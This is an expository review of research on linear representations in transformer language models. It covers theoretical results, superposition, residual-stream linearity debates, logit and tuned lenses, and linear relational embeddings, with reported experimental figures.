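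This argument requires probabilities of exactly zero, though not matching log-odds. If "queen" were only 1,000 times as likely as "king" after a female text, the best log-odds would be finite, about 6.9. Each pair's difference would then have to match the log-odds for that pair, so the ratios in the text would matter again.

The theorem also covers only two kinds of text. Jiang and colleagues use an example with three concepts to illustrate that when texts fix more than one concept, the directions of those concepts can depend on each other. In the example, the differences for the second concept are parallel only among tokens that share a value of the first. Separating the two concepts requires further kinds of text.

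In Theorem 5, the hidden states can also change. A simple case with two vectors a and b and the loss exp(−a·b) shows the main idea. Each step of gradient descent adds a small multiple of b to a and the same multiple of a to b. Their sum grows without changing direction, while their difference shrinks, so a and b become parallel. For the full problem, Jiang and colleagues assume that all the vectors start at right angles to each other and that those they compare start with equal lengths. The unembedding differences then align with each other and with h(f) − h(m), the difference between the hidden states.

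This would explain why ordinary angles can be meaningful even though the objective does not determine them. Every choice of A gives the same probabilities, but gradient descent from a typical random start would tend to reach coordinates in which the probe direction and the steering vector coincide.

### Simulations and Llama 2

Jiang and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data with three to seven concepts, which influenced each other in randomly chosen ways. The probability of each concept, given the ones that influence it, was a random number between 0.3 and 0.7. The vectors had as many dimensions as there were concepts. The table shows the average cosine similarity, after training, between vector differences that represent the same concept.

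| Concepts | Among unembeddings | Among hidden states | Between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.982 | 0.980 |
| 4 | 0.975 | 0.971 | 0.973 |
| 5 | 0.988 | 0.981 | 0.984 |
| 6 | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.990 |
| 7 | 0.995 | 0.972 | 0.981 |

The concepts in these simulations were generally not independent, so matching log-odds cannot fully explain the linear structure, which supports the role of gradient descent. But the dependencies were mild. No concept's odds, given its influences, were more extreme than 7 to 3, while the ruled-out tokens pushed the log-odds towards infinity. Such data favour the mechanism of Theorem 4. Jiang and colleagues report that linear structure also appeared when they left out some texts or tokens, used fewer dimensions than concepts, or trained with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent.

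In Llama 2, they compared differences between hidden states with differences between unembeddings. For each of four language pairs, they took 150 random samples of matching passages from books and discarded those with fewer than 20 or more than 150 tokens. They averaged the differences between the last hidden states of matching passages, then compared this average with the unembedding directions of the 27 concepts that Park and colleagues used. The French–Spanish difference was more similar to related language directions than to the directions of most other concepts.

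However, the similarities were lower than in the simulations, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to the complexity of natural language and to concepts that may need more than one dimension. The result is consistent with their theory but does not show that gradient descent is the cause, because any theory in which one vector can serve as both probe and steering vector would predict some alignment.

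### Does the architecture matter?

Jiang and colleagues conclude that linear structure is a by-product of learning conditional probabilities and is not specific to the model's architecture. But their proofs omit everything below the output layer, including attention and MLPs. In a real network, gradient descent changes shared weights rather than individual hidden states, so it may not be able to move h(f) without also moving the hidden states of many other texts. The theorems do not show that alignment still occurs under this constraint.

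The assumption that each token determines its concepts is also strong, since many words have several meanings and many tokens are only fragments of words. Jiang and colleagues note that it might fail in real language models. But it simplifies the proofs, and the results for Llama 2 suggest that some alignment remains without it.

The proofs do depend on one part of the architecture, the dot product before the softmax. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, tested what happens without it. They trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with an MLP in place of the usual output layer. In one run, the MLP reached about 95% accuracy on new problems, but a linear probe on the same hidden states reached only about 20%. In some other runs, the network arranged the numbers in a circular pattern, and the linear probe succeeded too.

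A network trained by gradient descent can therefore solve a task without making the answer linearly readable. This contradicts the broadest reading of Jiang and colleagues' claim, but not their theorems, which assume a dot product at the output. The usual output layer is itself a linear probe for the answer, so a linear probe could hardly have failed on a network with that layer. A narrower version of the claim seems right, namely that the existing proofs apply to any network that has a dot-product output and can produce the required hidden states.

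Saurez and colleagues reach a stronger, opposite conclusion, that transformers must have linear structure because their components exchange information through linear maps. One is the unembedding matrix. Another is the fixed matrix in attention that determines what passes from one position to another once the attention weights are set. Their theorem states that any feature decoded through such a map lies in a subspace that is the same in every context.

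The proof is that if a component reads a feature as w·h, only the part of h along w can affect the reading, and w does not change with the context. But the theorem covers, by definition, only features that a linear map can recover, so it doesn't show that the features a transformer needs are linearly readable. An MLP also begins with a linear map, but its nonlinear function lets it combine several readings into a feature that no single direction represents.

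The theorem applies to earlier layers than the others do. It covers the last layer for the unembedding matrix and the normalised input to any layer for attention. In both cases it establishes only that a linear map can read the feature, not that offsets are parallel.

Saurez and colleagues also claim that a word's own hidden state gives the direction for its concept, so the state for "France" gives the direction that represents France in "the country of the Eiffel Tower". They compared such states in the attention heads of Llama 3 8B, which carry out attention in parallel within each layer. In 91.5% of heads, the state for a country's name was more similar to the states for descriptions of that country than to those for descriptions of other countries. The figure was 97.6% for animals, 89.6% for emotions and 86.0% for cartoon characters.

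This is much weaker than the theorem behind it, in which the word's hidden state is proportional to the concept's direction and so contains nothing else. The hidden state for "France" also reflects that France is a country. In their own classifier, Saurez and colleagues subtract the average over all class words to remove such shared features.

### A direction that depends on a nonlinear step

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) include more of the transformer in their theory. They study why linear probes can separate true from false statements in language models. Unlike gender or royalty, truth is not an attribute of any single token. Whether "Paris" is true or false depends on which country the sentence is about.

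They first explain that predicting the next token would reward a model for tracking truth because false statements tend to occur together, so one false statement makes another more likely. In a collection of annotated news articles, 2.09% of the events that the annotators were certain about were false. If falsehoods were independent, both events would be false in about 0.04% of pairs from the same article, but both were false in 0.09%.

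Each example in the artificial data lists two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as France, Paris, Germany, Berlin. With some probability, both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that detects a wrong first attribute can assign a lower probability to the correct second attribute. If half the examples are true and there are many possible attributes, this reduces the prediction loss by up to one bit per example.

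The theory covers a transformer with normalisation, no MLP and one attention layer that attends equally to all earlier positions. Each token starts with a vector orthogonal to every other token's vector. At the position of "Paris", the hidden state before normalisation is then the sum of a vector that depends on the subject and a vector that depends on the attribute.

A linear probe cannot detect truth in such a sum. Its output for a subject and an attribute is one number for the subject plus another for the attribute, so the outputs for France–Paris and Germany–Berlin add up to the same total as those for France–Berlin and Germany–Paris. No cutoff can therefore put both true pairs on one side and both false pairs on the other.

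Normalisation makes truth linearly readable. In the trained model, attention adds roughly the following to the hidden state, where every vector on the right has the same length and is at right angles to the others unless they are the same vector:

from "France": −(France as input) + (Paris as output)

from "Paris": +(France as input) − (Paris as output)

For a true pair, the two contributions cancel. In a false pair, "Berlin" would instead contribute +(Germany as input) − (Berlin as output), which cancels nothing, so the hidden state is longer after a false statement than after a true one. Normalisation divides the hidden state by its length, so any part that was the same in both cases ends up smaller after the false statement. One such part marks the token's position in the sequence, and a linear probe that reads it can separate true statements from false ones.

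Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the separation exists only with normalisation. Their result applies to the normalised hidden state after the model's only attention layer, and it shows that a probe can read the distinction from that state, not that the offsets are parallel. The same effect makes the model's predictions more confident after true statements, because hidden states that are shorter before normalisation lead to larger scores after it.

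During gradient descent, the model first memorised which attribute belongs to which subject, and only later developed the parts of this arrangement that cancel. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a simplified version of the model can reach approximately this structure in three large gradient steps, even if all the training statements are true. But when a version that also learned where to attend was trained only on true statements, its attention concentrated on the current token. The information needed to judge the earlier statement was then no longer available, and the model failed to handle false statements.

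Word vectors could not have suggested this mechanism. It relies on a nonlinear step that word2vec and GloVe lack, and it produces a direction that represents whether two tokens match. A table with one vector per word has no such direction.

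## Whether the residual stream makes inner layers linear

Arguments that concepts in a transformer's middle layers should also be directions usually start from the residual stream, because it runs through every layer. The output layer alone cannot explain linear structure in earlier layers.

### Reading and writing with matrices

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as having a "deeply linear structure". Every attention and MLP step "reads" the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, then "writes" to it by multiplying the step's result by another matrix and adding the product to the stream. The stream computes nothing, and whatever one step adds stays there unless a later step subtracts it.

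Suppose an early MLP detects French text and adds a·v to the stream, where v is a fixed vector and a is the strength of the evidence. A neuron many layers later takes the dot product of the stream with its input weights w, so its input contains the term a(w·v). If w points along v and is at right angles to the other directions in use, this single row of weights makes the neuron respond to French alone, and the layers in between don't have to do anything. Elhage and colleagues call the product of one layer's output matrix and a later layer's input matrix "virtual weights", because it acts like a direct connection between the two layers.

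One can also rotate the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the output. A concept that occupies a single coordinate before the rotation may span hundreds afterwards, but it is still a direction.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives three reasons to expect networks to represent features as directions. First, a neuron that compares its input with a template responds more strongly the better the match, so it naturally produces an amount along a direction. Second, the next layer can read a feature represented this way in one step, as in the French example. Third, once a layer has learned a response to a direction, the response carries over to new inputs that contain that direction. The paper adds that the features themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input, and that only the step from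 features to vectors is linear.

The earlier example of man, woman, king and queen on a line at 0, 1, 5 and 6 gives an idea of what the alternative costs. A linear probe for gender fails there, but three neurons succeed:

ReLU(h) − 1.25·ReLU(h − 1) + 1.25·ReLU(h − 5),

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The result is 0 for "man" and "king" and 1 for "woman" and "queen". The network needs three neurons and an extra MLP step for something that a single weight could do if gender were a direction. That is affordable for one concept but expensive for thousands. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that a network with several layers can retrieve information from nonlinear representations, and they describe their view that this is inefficient as an intuition.

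### More features than dimensions

A single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. By layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, the earlier MLPs together have about 100 times as many, and they all send their outputs through the stream. An n-dimensional space can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold exponentially many that are almost perpendicular. Using these almost perpendicular directions to store more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

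*Toy Models of Superposition* trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon have a cosine similarity of 0.31, so an active feature also produces a weaker signal along its neighbours' directions. A nonlinear step can filter out this interference as long as few features are active at once.

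The toy networks used a matrix to store features, so they could only represent them as directions. The experiment therefore shows how directions can share a space, but not whether a network would learn to use directions if it had other options. Garg and colleagues prove that exponentially many features can be stored as directions and read linearly. This answers an objection about capacity, but it doesn't show that training would lead a network to store features this way.

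A commenter on an informal post, *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*, suggests why crowded features might be represented as directions. If features overlap, reading one picks up some interference *e* from the others. With a linear reading, switching on a feature of strength *a* raises the result from *e* to *e* + *a*, an increase that doesn't depend on the interference. If the reading were squared, the increase would be *a*² + 2*ae*, which depends on what else is active. The commenter suspects that directions are provably the most robust choice, but did not know of a proof. The post's author replied that a network that memorises its data could use nonlinear storage to reduce interference, so the advantage may apply only to solutions that generalise.

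### Hewitt's objection

John Hewitt objects to the word "linear" in his note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*. He accepts that a hidden state is a sum of contributions. If f₁, f₂ and f₃ are three successive steps and h₀ is the token embedding, then

h₃ = h₀ + f₁(h₀) + f₂(h₁) + f₃(h₂).

If we add a steering vector v to h₁, f₂ receives h₁ + v, so its output changes. The input to f₃ then changes by v plus the change in f₂'s output. Attention also draws on the other positions in the text. The new h₃ is still a sum, but most of its terms are different, so it generally doesn't change by v or by a simple function of v.

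A layer with a residual connection can still be nonlinear. Suppose a layer takes a single number h and outputs h + ReLU(h − 1). Adding 1 to the input raises the output by 1 if h is 0 (from 0 to 1), but by 2 if h is 1 (from 1 to 3). With three such layers in a row, adding 1 to the first layer's input raises the final output by 1 if h starts at 0 and by 8 if it starts at 1.

Hewitt also argues that this kind of linearity doesn't require residual connections. In a network without them, each hidden state is the output of the latest step, which is still a weighted sum of all the contributions so far, with a weight of one on the latest and zero on the others. Every network would therefore count as linear if being a weighted sum of contributions were enough.

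Residual connections don't make the inner layers linear, but they do carry a vector v added to h₁ directly to later layers. The new h₃ equals the old h₃ plus v plus the changes in the outputs of f₂ and f₃. In a plain network, v can affect h₃ only through f₂ and f₃. If the changes in those outputs are small compared with v, the result is nearly additive. We can find out whether they are small only by measuring them.

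Hewitt also denies that the steps read and write linearly. Starting with a matrix doesn't make a function linear, and the first matrix of an MLP usually lets every direction in the stream through. Layer normalisation adds a further nonlinearity, because it makes the reading along one direction depend on the values along others. Suppose a hidden state has the value 3 along one direction and zero along all others, and normalisation scales it to length one, so that a reading along this direction gives 1. If another layer adds 4 along a perpendicular direction before normalisation, the length becomes 5 and the reading falls to 0.6.

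Elhage and colleagues (2021) treat normalisation as a common factor that rescales all readings of a hidden state together, so their proportions stay the same. Adding a small vector to the hidden state also changes this scaling only slightly. A vector one tenth as long as the state and at right angles to it lengthens the state by only 0.5%. Hewitt's argument against linear writing assumes that normalisation comes after the MLP. In the models that Elhage and colleagues describe, it comes before each step, so what an MLP writes is linear in the activations of its neurons.

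The two sides disagree less about the mathematics than the papers' titles suggest. Elhage and colleagues mostly analysed transformers without MLPs. They say that they cannot analyse MLPs in the same way because of the nonlinear function, and that MLPs make up two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

Hewitt says that his note is not about the linear representation hypothesis. He accepts that predictions are log-linear in the last layer and that adding vectors to the stream works to some extent in practice. He also thinks residual connections very likely make it easier to learn functions that use the additive flow of information. He objects to citing the architecture as a reason to trust a method before anyone has tested it. His objection matters most for steering, whose effect depends on all the later layers. It doesn't affect the claim that the next layer can read a direction with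 little computation, because that claim is about a single step.

### Reading predictions from middle layers

The logit lens, which the LessWrong user nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, multiplies a middle layer's hidden state by the unembeddings, as though the network ended there. According to *PatchLens* (2026), early layers often yield superficial or seemingly unrelated tokens, while later layers typically converge on the final answer. The method assumes that a middle layer's hidden state is already in the format that the output layer uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls this assumption a critical limitation, and Hewitt argues that nothing in the architecture guarantees it.

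Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, measured how often the assumption fails in Mistral 7B, which has 32 blocks, numbered 0 to 31. He applied the model's output head to three of these blocks and also trained a new head for each, consisting of a normalisation and a matrix. The table gives the share of tokens for which each head's top prediction matched the full model's.

| Block | Original head (%) | Trained head (%) |
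|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5.5 | 30.2 |
| 23 | 19.6 | 40.4 |
| 27 | 33.7 | 49.4 |

The trained heads are also linear apart from the normalisation, so much of the information could be read linearly at block 15, but along different directions from those the output layer uses. Some of the heads' agreement may come from common tokens that are easy to guess. The heads were trained on little data, and with more, heads in three models reached between 35% and 53%.

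The tuned lens is a more systematic version of the same idea. It learns an affine map for each layer, which transforms the hidden state before the unembeddings score it (*LLM Microscope*, 2025). *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that in early layers the tuned lens mostly yields very common tokens, while the logit lens mostly yields tokens outside the thousand most common. A nearly random reading would also mostly yield such tokens, since they make up nearly the whole vocabulary.

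Another commenter on *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*, who had looked for gender directions, estimates that the best direction for a concept turns slightly at every layer, so that the best directions 15 layers apart have a cosine similarity below 0.5 (an angle of more than 60 degrees). If that is typical, the residual stream preserves information but changes its direction, and the geometry of the output layer is weak evidence about the geometry of the middle layers.

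### Similarity between neighbouring layers

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, measured how close the step from one layer to the next comes to being linear. They took the hidden states of many tokens after two consecutive layers, centred both sets and scaled each to a total size of one. If X and Y are the results, their score is

1 − min ‖XA − Y‖²,

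where the minimum is over all matrices A. The score is one if a single matrix turns every hidden state into the next, and zero if no matrix helps at all. It adapts a measure called Procrustes similarity, which allows only rotations and reflections. In decoder models including GPT, Llama, OPT and BLOOM, the scores were close to one, typically around 0.99.

Such a score is easier to reach than it sounds, because each layer adds its output to a copy of its input. Suppose the output is one tenth as long as the input, and no matrix can predict any of it from the input. If the input has squared length 1, the sum has squared length 1.01, of which only 0.01 is unexplained, so the score is 1 − 0.01/1.01 ≈ 0.99. A layer whose output is entirely nonlinear could therefore still reach the reported value. Over 32 such layers, the unpredictable part could grow to about 27% of the total squared length.

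Razzhigaev and colleagues found that each layer adds little to its input, and that the linearity score drops considerably when they subtract that input from the layer's output. They also point out that a series of nearly linear blocks can be nonlinear overall.

Even a perfect score would not show that concepts are directions. A layer that copies its input scores 1, whatever the input looks like. If "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" lie on a line at 0, 1, 5 and 6, gender cannot be read linearly from their positions before or after copying. If a layer without a residual connection instead replaces these numbers with the output of the three neurons described above, gender becomes a perfect direction, but the layer scores only about 0.04 because the best linear fit explains almost none of the change.

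The linearity of layers and the linear readability of concepts also diverged in training. Razzhigaev and colleagues report that the layer linearity score gradually falls during pretraining, while the model is learning its concepts. One reason may be that, as *A Reproducibility Study of Partial Residual Ablations in Pre-LN Transformers* (2026) notes, the standard choice of starting weights is based on the assumption that copying dominates early on. Razzhigaev and colleagues also trained a 650-million-parameter model with a penalty on the angle between consecutive hidden states. Its layers became less linear, yet linear probes on a story-completion task did better than on the ordinary model. This result comes from a single task and a small model, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if linear layers made concepts linearly readable.

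### Tests of individual layers

More recent studies measure only what a layer adds. Salfati fitted a linear map from each block's input to what the block adds, and reported R², the share of the variance that the fit explains. In Mistral 7B, R² rose from 0.17 in the first block to 0.58 in block 15 and 0.93 in the last. These figures are rough because the calibration text had only 8,192 tokens, while the hidden states have 4,096 dimensions. In GPT-2, R² was about 0.95 throughout.

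In *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, Whipp (2026) found a much less regular pattern in GPT-2. He fitted a linear map to each MLP alone and tested it on held-out text. R² was 0.996 in the third block but 0.22 in the ninth. Pythia-160m has the same size and activation function, but its R² values across blocks are quite different. In the second block, for example, R² was 0.45, compared with 0.95 in GPT-2. Whipp concludes that training, not architecture, determines how linear an MLP is. This makes it harder to derive linear behaviour from the transformer's design, although the three models he tested were all small.

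According to *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026), in 70% of GPT-2 Medium's layers, replacing the MLP with a linear function raises perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by less than 3%. Which tokens need the nonlinear MLP depends on context. Lists of such tokens from one part of Wikipedia did not predict which tokens needed it in another part (the correlation was 0.04).

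When Salfati replaced Mistral's last block with a linear map, perplexity rose by only 1.71, but replacing five blocks one after another raised it by 151. Each replacement changes the inputs to later blocks, so the linear fits no longer suit those inputs. Hewitt describes much the same problem for steering vectors.

A linear map between two layers could also have a high R² and still miss much of what the model uses for its predictions. In GPT-2, Salfati kept only the 256 directions with the most variance out of 768. The other directions held only about 0.1% of the variance, but removing them raised perplexity from 47 to 145.

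None of these studies tests whether the residual stream causes concepts to become directions. The obvious test is to train the same transformer with and without residual connections and compare linear probes. But when *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) removed them from a small Llama-style transformer, training failed.

*Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections* (2025) compared networks with and without skip connections, which, like residual connections, carry values past intermediate layers. This was feasible because the networks were tiny, with five hidden layers of four neurons each. These networks divide their inputs into regions and are exactly linear within each one. Those with skip connections had more regions, even before training. More regions generally mean a less linear function, so skip connections do not seem to make the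 function as a whole more linear, though they could still favour linear features inside the network.

### What the argument takes from word vectors

The argument from architecture is based on the matrices at the start and end of each step and on the limited width of the residual stream. Word2vec and GloVe have no residual stream and no later layers that read from one, so the argument would be just as strong without their word-analogy results.

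Elhage and colleagues (2021) make one connection to word embeddings. A transformer with every layer removed has only its token embeddings and unembeddings, so at best it can predict each token from the one before it. They compare this to Levy and Goldberg's finding that word embeddings factorise a table of co-occurrence statistics. Every full-sized transformer has the same direct path from embedding to unembedding, which helps it predict "Obama" after "Barack". But this path is a small part of what the network computes, and it bypasses the inner layers.

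*Toy Models of Superposition* lists word-vector arithmetic first among the observations that motivated the idea of features as directions, along with similar arithmetic in image generators and interpretable neurons in vision networks. Elhage and colleagues use these results as evidence that networks have linear features. They offer the architecture as a reason why, and none of the three reasons they give depends on the word-vector analogies.

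By 2022, the success of word vectors and the transformer's architecture had therefore given researchers two largely separate reasons to expect linear directions in the inner layers. The architecture was a good reason to look for them with linear probes, but a weaker reason to expect steering to work. The success of word vectors is no evidence that the residual stream produces linear structure, and it suggests that such structure can have other causes.

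## Which relations a linear map can read from a transformer

Relations between words were the original evidence for linear structure in word vectors, so they are a natural test of whether transformers have it too. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) examined 47 relations, such as the one between musicians and their instruments. For each, they tested whether a single linear map could replace the many layers that the model uses to get from a subject (Miles Davis) to its object (trumpet).

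### The linear relational embedding

In the text "Miles Davis plays the", let s be the hidden state at the last token of the name, after some middle layer. Let o be the last hidden state at "the", from which the output layer predicts "trumpet". The layers in between compute o from s, so o = F(s), where F also depends on the rest of the text. F is highly nonlinear overall, but near any particular subject s₀ it is approximately linear:

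F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + W(s − s₀) = Ws + b, with b = F(s₀) − Ws₀.

W is the Jacobian of F at s₀, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which coordinate i of o changes as coordinate j of s changes. The approximation always works for subjects very close to s₀. A relation counts as linear only if the same W and b also work for subjects further away. For example, a map computed from Miles Davis must also give the right instrument for Cat Stevens.

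Hernandez and colleagues compute W and b for each of eight subjects and average them. Each prompt begins with the facts about the other seven subjects, to show what kind of answer should follow. They call the averaged map a linear relational embedding (LRE), a term from earlier work by Paccanaro and Hinton. Its faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which its top prediction matches the transformer's.

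The averaged W underestimates how much o changes from one subject to another, so they multiply it by a constant β. In GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, they chose β = 2.25, which raised the average faithfulness from 43% to 59%. With β = 0, the map predicts the same token for every subject, and this matches the transformer's prediction 17% of the time.

A faithful LRE is linear in the sense of a probe. If we ignore the final normalisation, the score it gives to a possible answer y is

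u(y)·(Ws + b) = (Wᵀu(y))·s + u(y)·b,

where u(y) is the unembedding of y and Wᵀ is the transpose of W. This is a linear reading of s along the direction Wᵀu(y), plus a constant. An LRE is therefore a collection of linear probes, one for every token in the vocabulary, which all come from the same matrix. It doesn't require the offsets between subjects and objects to be parallel.

### Offsets as a special case

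If W is the identity matrix, the map becomes s + b, which is the word-vector offset. Hernandez and colleagues tested this version, taking b as the average of o − s over eight examples. They also tested the logit lens, which applies the output layer directly to s, a linear regression trained on eight examples, and an LRE that starts from the token embedding instead of a middle layer. The ordinary LRE was the most faithful method for every type of relation. Regression was at a disadvantage because it learned from only eight pairs of vectors, whereas each Jacobian of GPT-J contains about 17 million derivatives.

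A matrix can map different hidden states to the same prediction, which adding a fixed offset cannot do. For example, two trumpeters have different hidden states, which may reflect where they were born and when they lived. An offset keeps these differences in the prediction, while a matrix can discard everything except the instrument. Offsets had the same problem in word vectors, where several cities in one state had different vectors and so could not all have the same offset to the state.

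However, this comparison is harder on offsets than the original analogy test was. Word2vec keeps all its word vectors in one space, but here s comes from a middle layer and o from the last one. Suppose that at the middle layer the object were exactly at s + d for every subject, and that the remaining layers multiplied everything by the same matrix A. Then

o = A(s + d) = As + Ad,

which is an LRE with W = A. The offset baseline would fail even though the relation was a perfect offset at the middle layer. Its low score shows that a fixed offset cannot bridge the two layers, but there may still be offsets within a layer.

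*Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) argues that for some relations, including capitals, an important step is an MLP adding a vector to the residual stream. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) reports that the parallelogram method works better on hidden states after they are transformed with the weights of attention heads that copy word meanings. Both results suggest that some relations still correspond to vector offsets in transformers, although other information in the hidden state can obscure them.

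### Results for 47 relations

The 47 relations covered facts, everyday knowledge, word forms and biases, such as the gender that a model associates with an occupation. Hernandez and colleagues tested GPT-J, GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-13B, each only on facts that it predicted correctly. In GPT-J, faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half of the relations.

They also tested whether the maps could steer the model. To make GPT-J continue "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar", they added W⁻¹(o′ − o) to the hidden state of Miles Davis, where o and o′ are the last hidden states that the model computes for Miles Davis and Cat Stevens. They inverted only the strongest directions of W, because the weak ones mostly contribute noise. The edit produced the intended answer 81% of the time on average.

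The table shows some of these results. The last column comes from *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026), which measured faithfulness again in a newer model, OLMo 3 7B.

| Relation | Distinct answers | Faithfulness, GPT-J (%) | Successful edits, GPT-J (%) | Faithfulness, OLMo 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative | 57 | 98 | 94 | not tested |
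| Verb to past tense | 76 | 95 | 97 | not tested |
| Country to largest city | 24 | 92 | 99 | 92 |
| Country to capital | 24 | 88 | 99 | 88 |
| Person to native language | 30 | 65 | 87 | 92 |
| Landmark to country | 91 | 36 | 68 | 80 |
| Company to headquarters | 163 | 21 | 49 | 54 |
| Pokémon to its evolution | 44 | 15 | 25 | 32 |
| Person to mother | 962 | 14 | 39 | 7 |
| Person to father | 968 | 7 | 28 | 7 |
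| Company to CEO | 287 | 6 | 31 | 5 |

The higher values for OLMo 3 may partly reflect different tuning. Rohweder and colleagues chose the layer and β separately for each relation, using the same subjects they then scored. Hernandez and colleagues used one β for the whole model and chose the layer that gave the most successful edits, which is not always the most faithful.

The failures at the bottom of the table are much more stable. GPT-J named the right CEO for between 69 and 90 of 298 companies (the 2023 paper gives both figures), yet no linear method matched its answers more than 6% of the time. The order of the relations was also similar across models. GPT-J's faithfulness scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with GPT-2 XL's and 0.71 with LLaMA-13B's.

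For almost every relation, edits succeeded more often than the maps predicted correctly. This is probably partly because editing is easier, since the target o′ comes from running the transformer on another subject and the LRE doesn't have to predict the answer. So a 31% edit success rate for CEOs doesn't mean that the map can read CEOs from companies.

LREs can also recover information that the model doesn't use in its answer. Hernandez and colleagues repeated falsehoods in the prompt, for example that the capital of England is Oslo, which led GPT-J to repeat them and give the true answer for only 2% of 11,891 such prompts. When they applied the LRE to the last mention of the subject ("England"), it ranked the true answer first in 54% of cases.

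### Properties instead of relations

A map that works for a relation does not necessarily represent that relation. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. They used the original 47 relations and an extended set of 79, in GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B. Unlike Hernandez and colleagues, they trained their maps on examples and scored them against the true answer instead of the model's own answer.

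Many maps were interchangeable. The map from occupations to the gender a model associates with them also worked for personality traits and university degrees. Accuracy was about 65% whichever of the three a map was trained on and whichever it was tested on, and the occupation map did slightly better on traits than the map trained on traits. Maps for relations whose answer is a country were also interchangeable with one another. Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as the country or gender associated with something, rather than specific relations.

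The gender result is weak evidence on its own, because there are only two possible answers, and a map that always gave the more common one would be right at least half the time. The country result is harder to explain by guessing. Other maps just copied part of the subject, such as the map from a theorem to the mathematician it is named after. The map from a word to its first letter also worked for superlatives, probably because "tall" and "tallest" can begin with the same token. Some of the high scores for word forms in the table above may therefore reflect copying more than grammar.

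The overlap between maps also makes them easy to compress. The 47 matrices for GPT-J have 788 million entries in total, but Christ and colleagues replaced them with a shared model of less than a million parameters and got higher accuracy. On subjects it had not seen in training, the shared model averaged 42% across the 79 relations, a modest improvement over the 30% from always giving the most common answer. It produced good maps for new relations only if they closely resembled one it had been trained on, except in arithmetic, where training on relations such as "plus 6" let it reach 96% on new ones of the same kind.

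If the matrix W extracts the country, the choice between its capital and its largest city must come from elsewhere, and Rohweder and colleagues found that it comes mostly from the added vector b. They took 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and for which OLMo 3 answers both questions correctly. The LRE for capitals got 12 of them right, and it still got 12 right when they replaced its W with the one from the largest-city LRE. Giving the largest-city LRE the W for capitals reduced its correct answers from 12 to 8. In both cases W was still needed, because b alone never produced a correct city.

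Two relations between athletes and their sport gave much the same result. In this respect, an LRE resembles a word-vector offset more than the baseline test suggests. The added vector specifies the relation, and the matrix W carries over the model's information about the subject. But W is not completely interchangeable, since only 6 of the 12 correct capitals remained when it came from a question about currencies. The evidence covers two pairs of relations, with fewer than 25 subjects each.

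Hierarchies raise the opposite problem, because one phrase can describe several relations. "Part of" connects Osaka to Japan and Japan to Eastern Asia. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) fits a separate LRE for each level of five hierarchies: locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. From each LRE it derives a direction for every category, such as "part of Japan", and assigns a subject to the category with the largest dot product. It tests the maps on branches that were not in the training data. For locations, it trains on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tests on Asia and Africa.

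Across four models, accuracy ranged from 53% for research topics to 98% for organisations. This test is easier than faithfulness because the answer is chosen from a list of categories instead of the whole vocabulary. Edits with the same directions succeeded 12% to 75% of the time. Success rates were lowest for research topics and in the largest model, Qwen3 14B.

When Sakata and colleagues used one hierarchy's maps on another, accuracy often remained fairly high, but the edits usually stopped working. The directions that influence the model's answer therefore seem to differ between places, people and organisms, even when the relation between a thing and its category has the same name. A single LRE for "is a kind of" would probably fail for steering, although the relation is approximately linear within each hierarchy.

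### Why facts might be linearly readable

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of how a network could store facts in this form. Suppose the network has to learn R facts about each of N people, such as birthplace, occupation and native language. It could assign each person an arbitrary vector and store the facts in the MLP, which would then work as a large lookup table. Or it could store the facts in each person's vector by making that vector a sum with one term per relation. A small MLP could then pick out the term that answers the question.

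They prove that in the second arrangement the number of dimensions only needs to grow in proportion to R log N, even with a small MLP. For any one relation, a fixed linear map can read the answer from the person's vector, but choosing the right relation is nonlinear.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on random facts about 4,096 subjects to see whether gradient descent finds this arrangement. The transformer learned up to 16 relations perfectly with 128 dimensions. A linear map for each relation could read the answers from the subjects' embeddings almost without error, including for subjects not used to fit the map. When the researchers fixed the embeddings at random values, the transformer needed 512 dimensions to learn 16 relations, and linear maps could read nothing from the embeddings.

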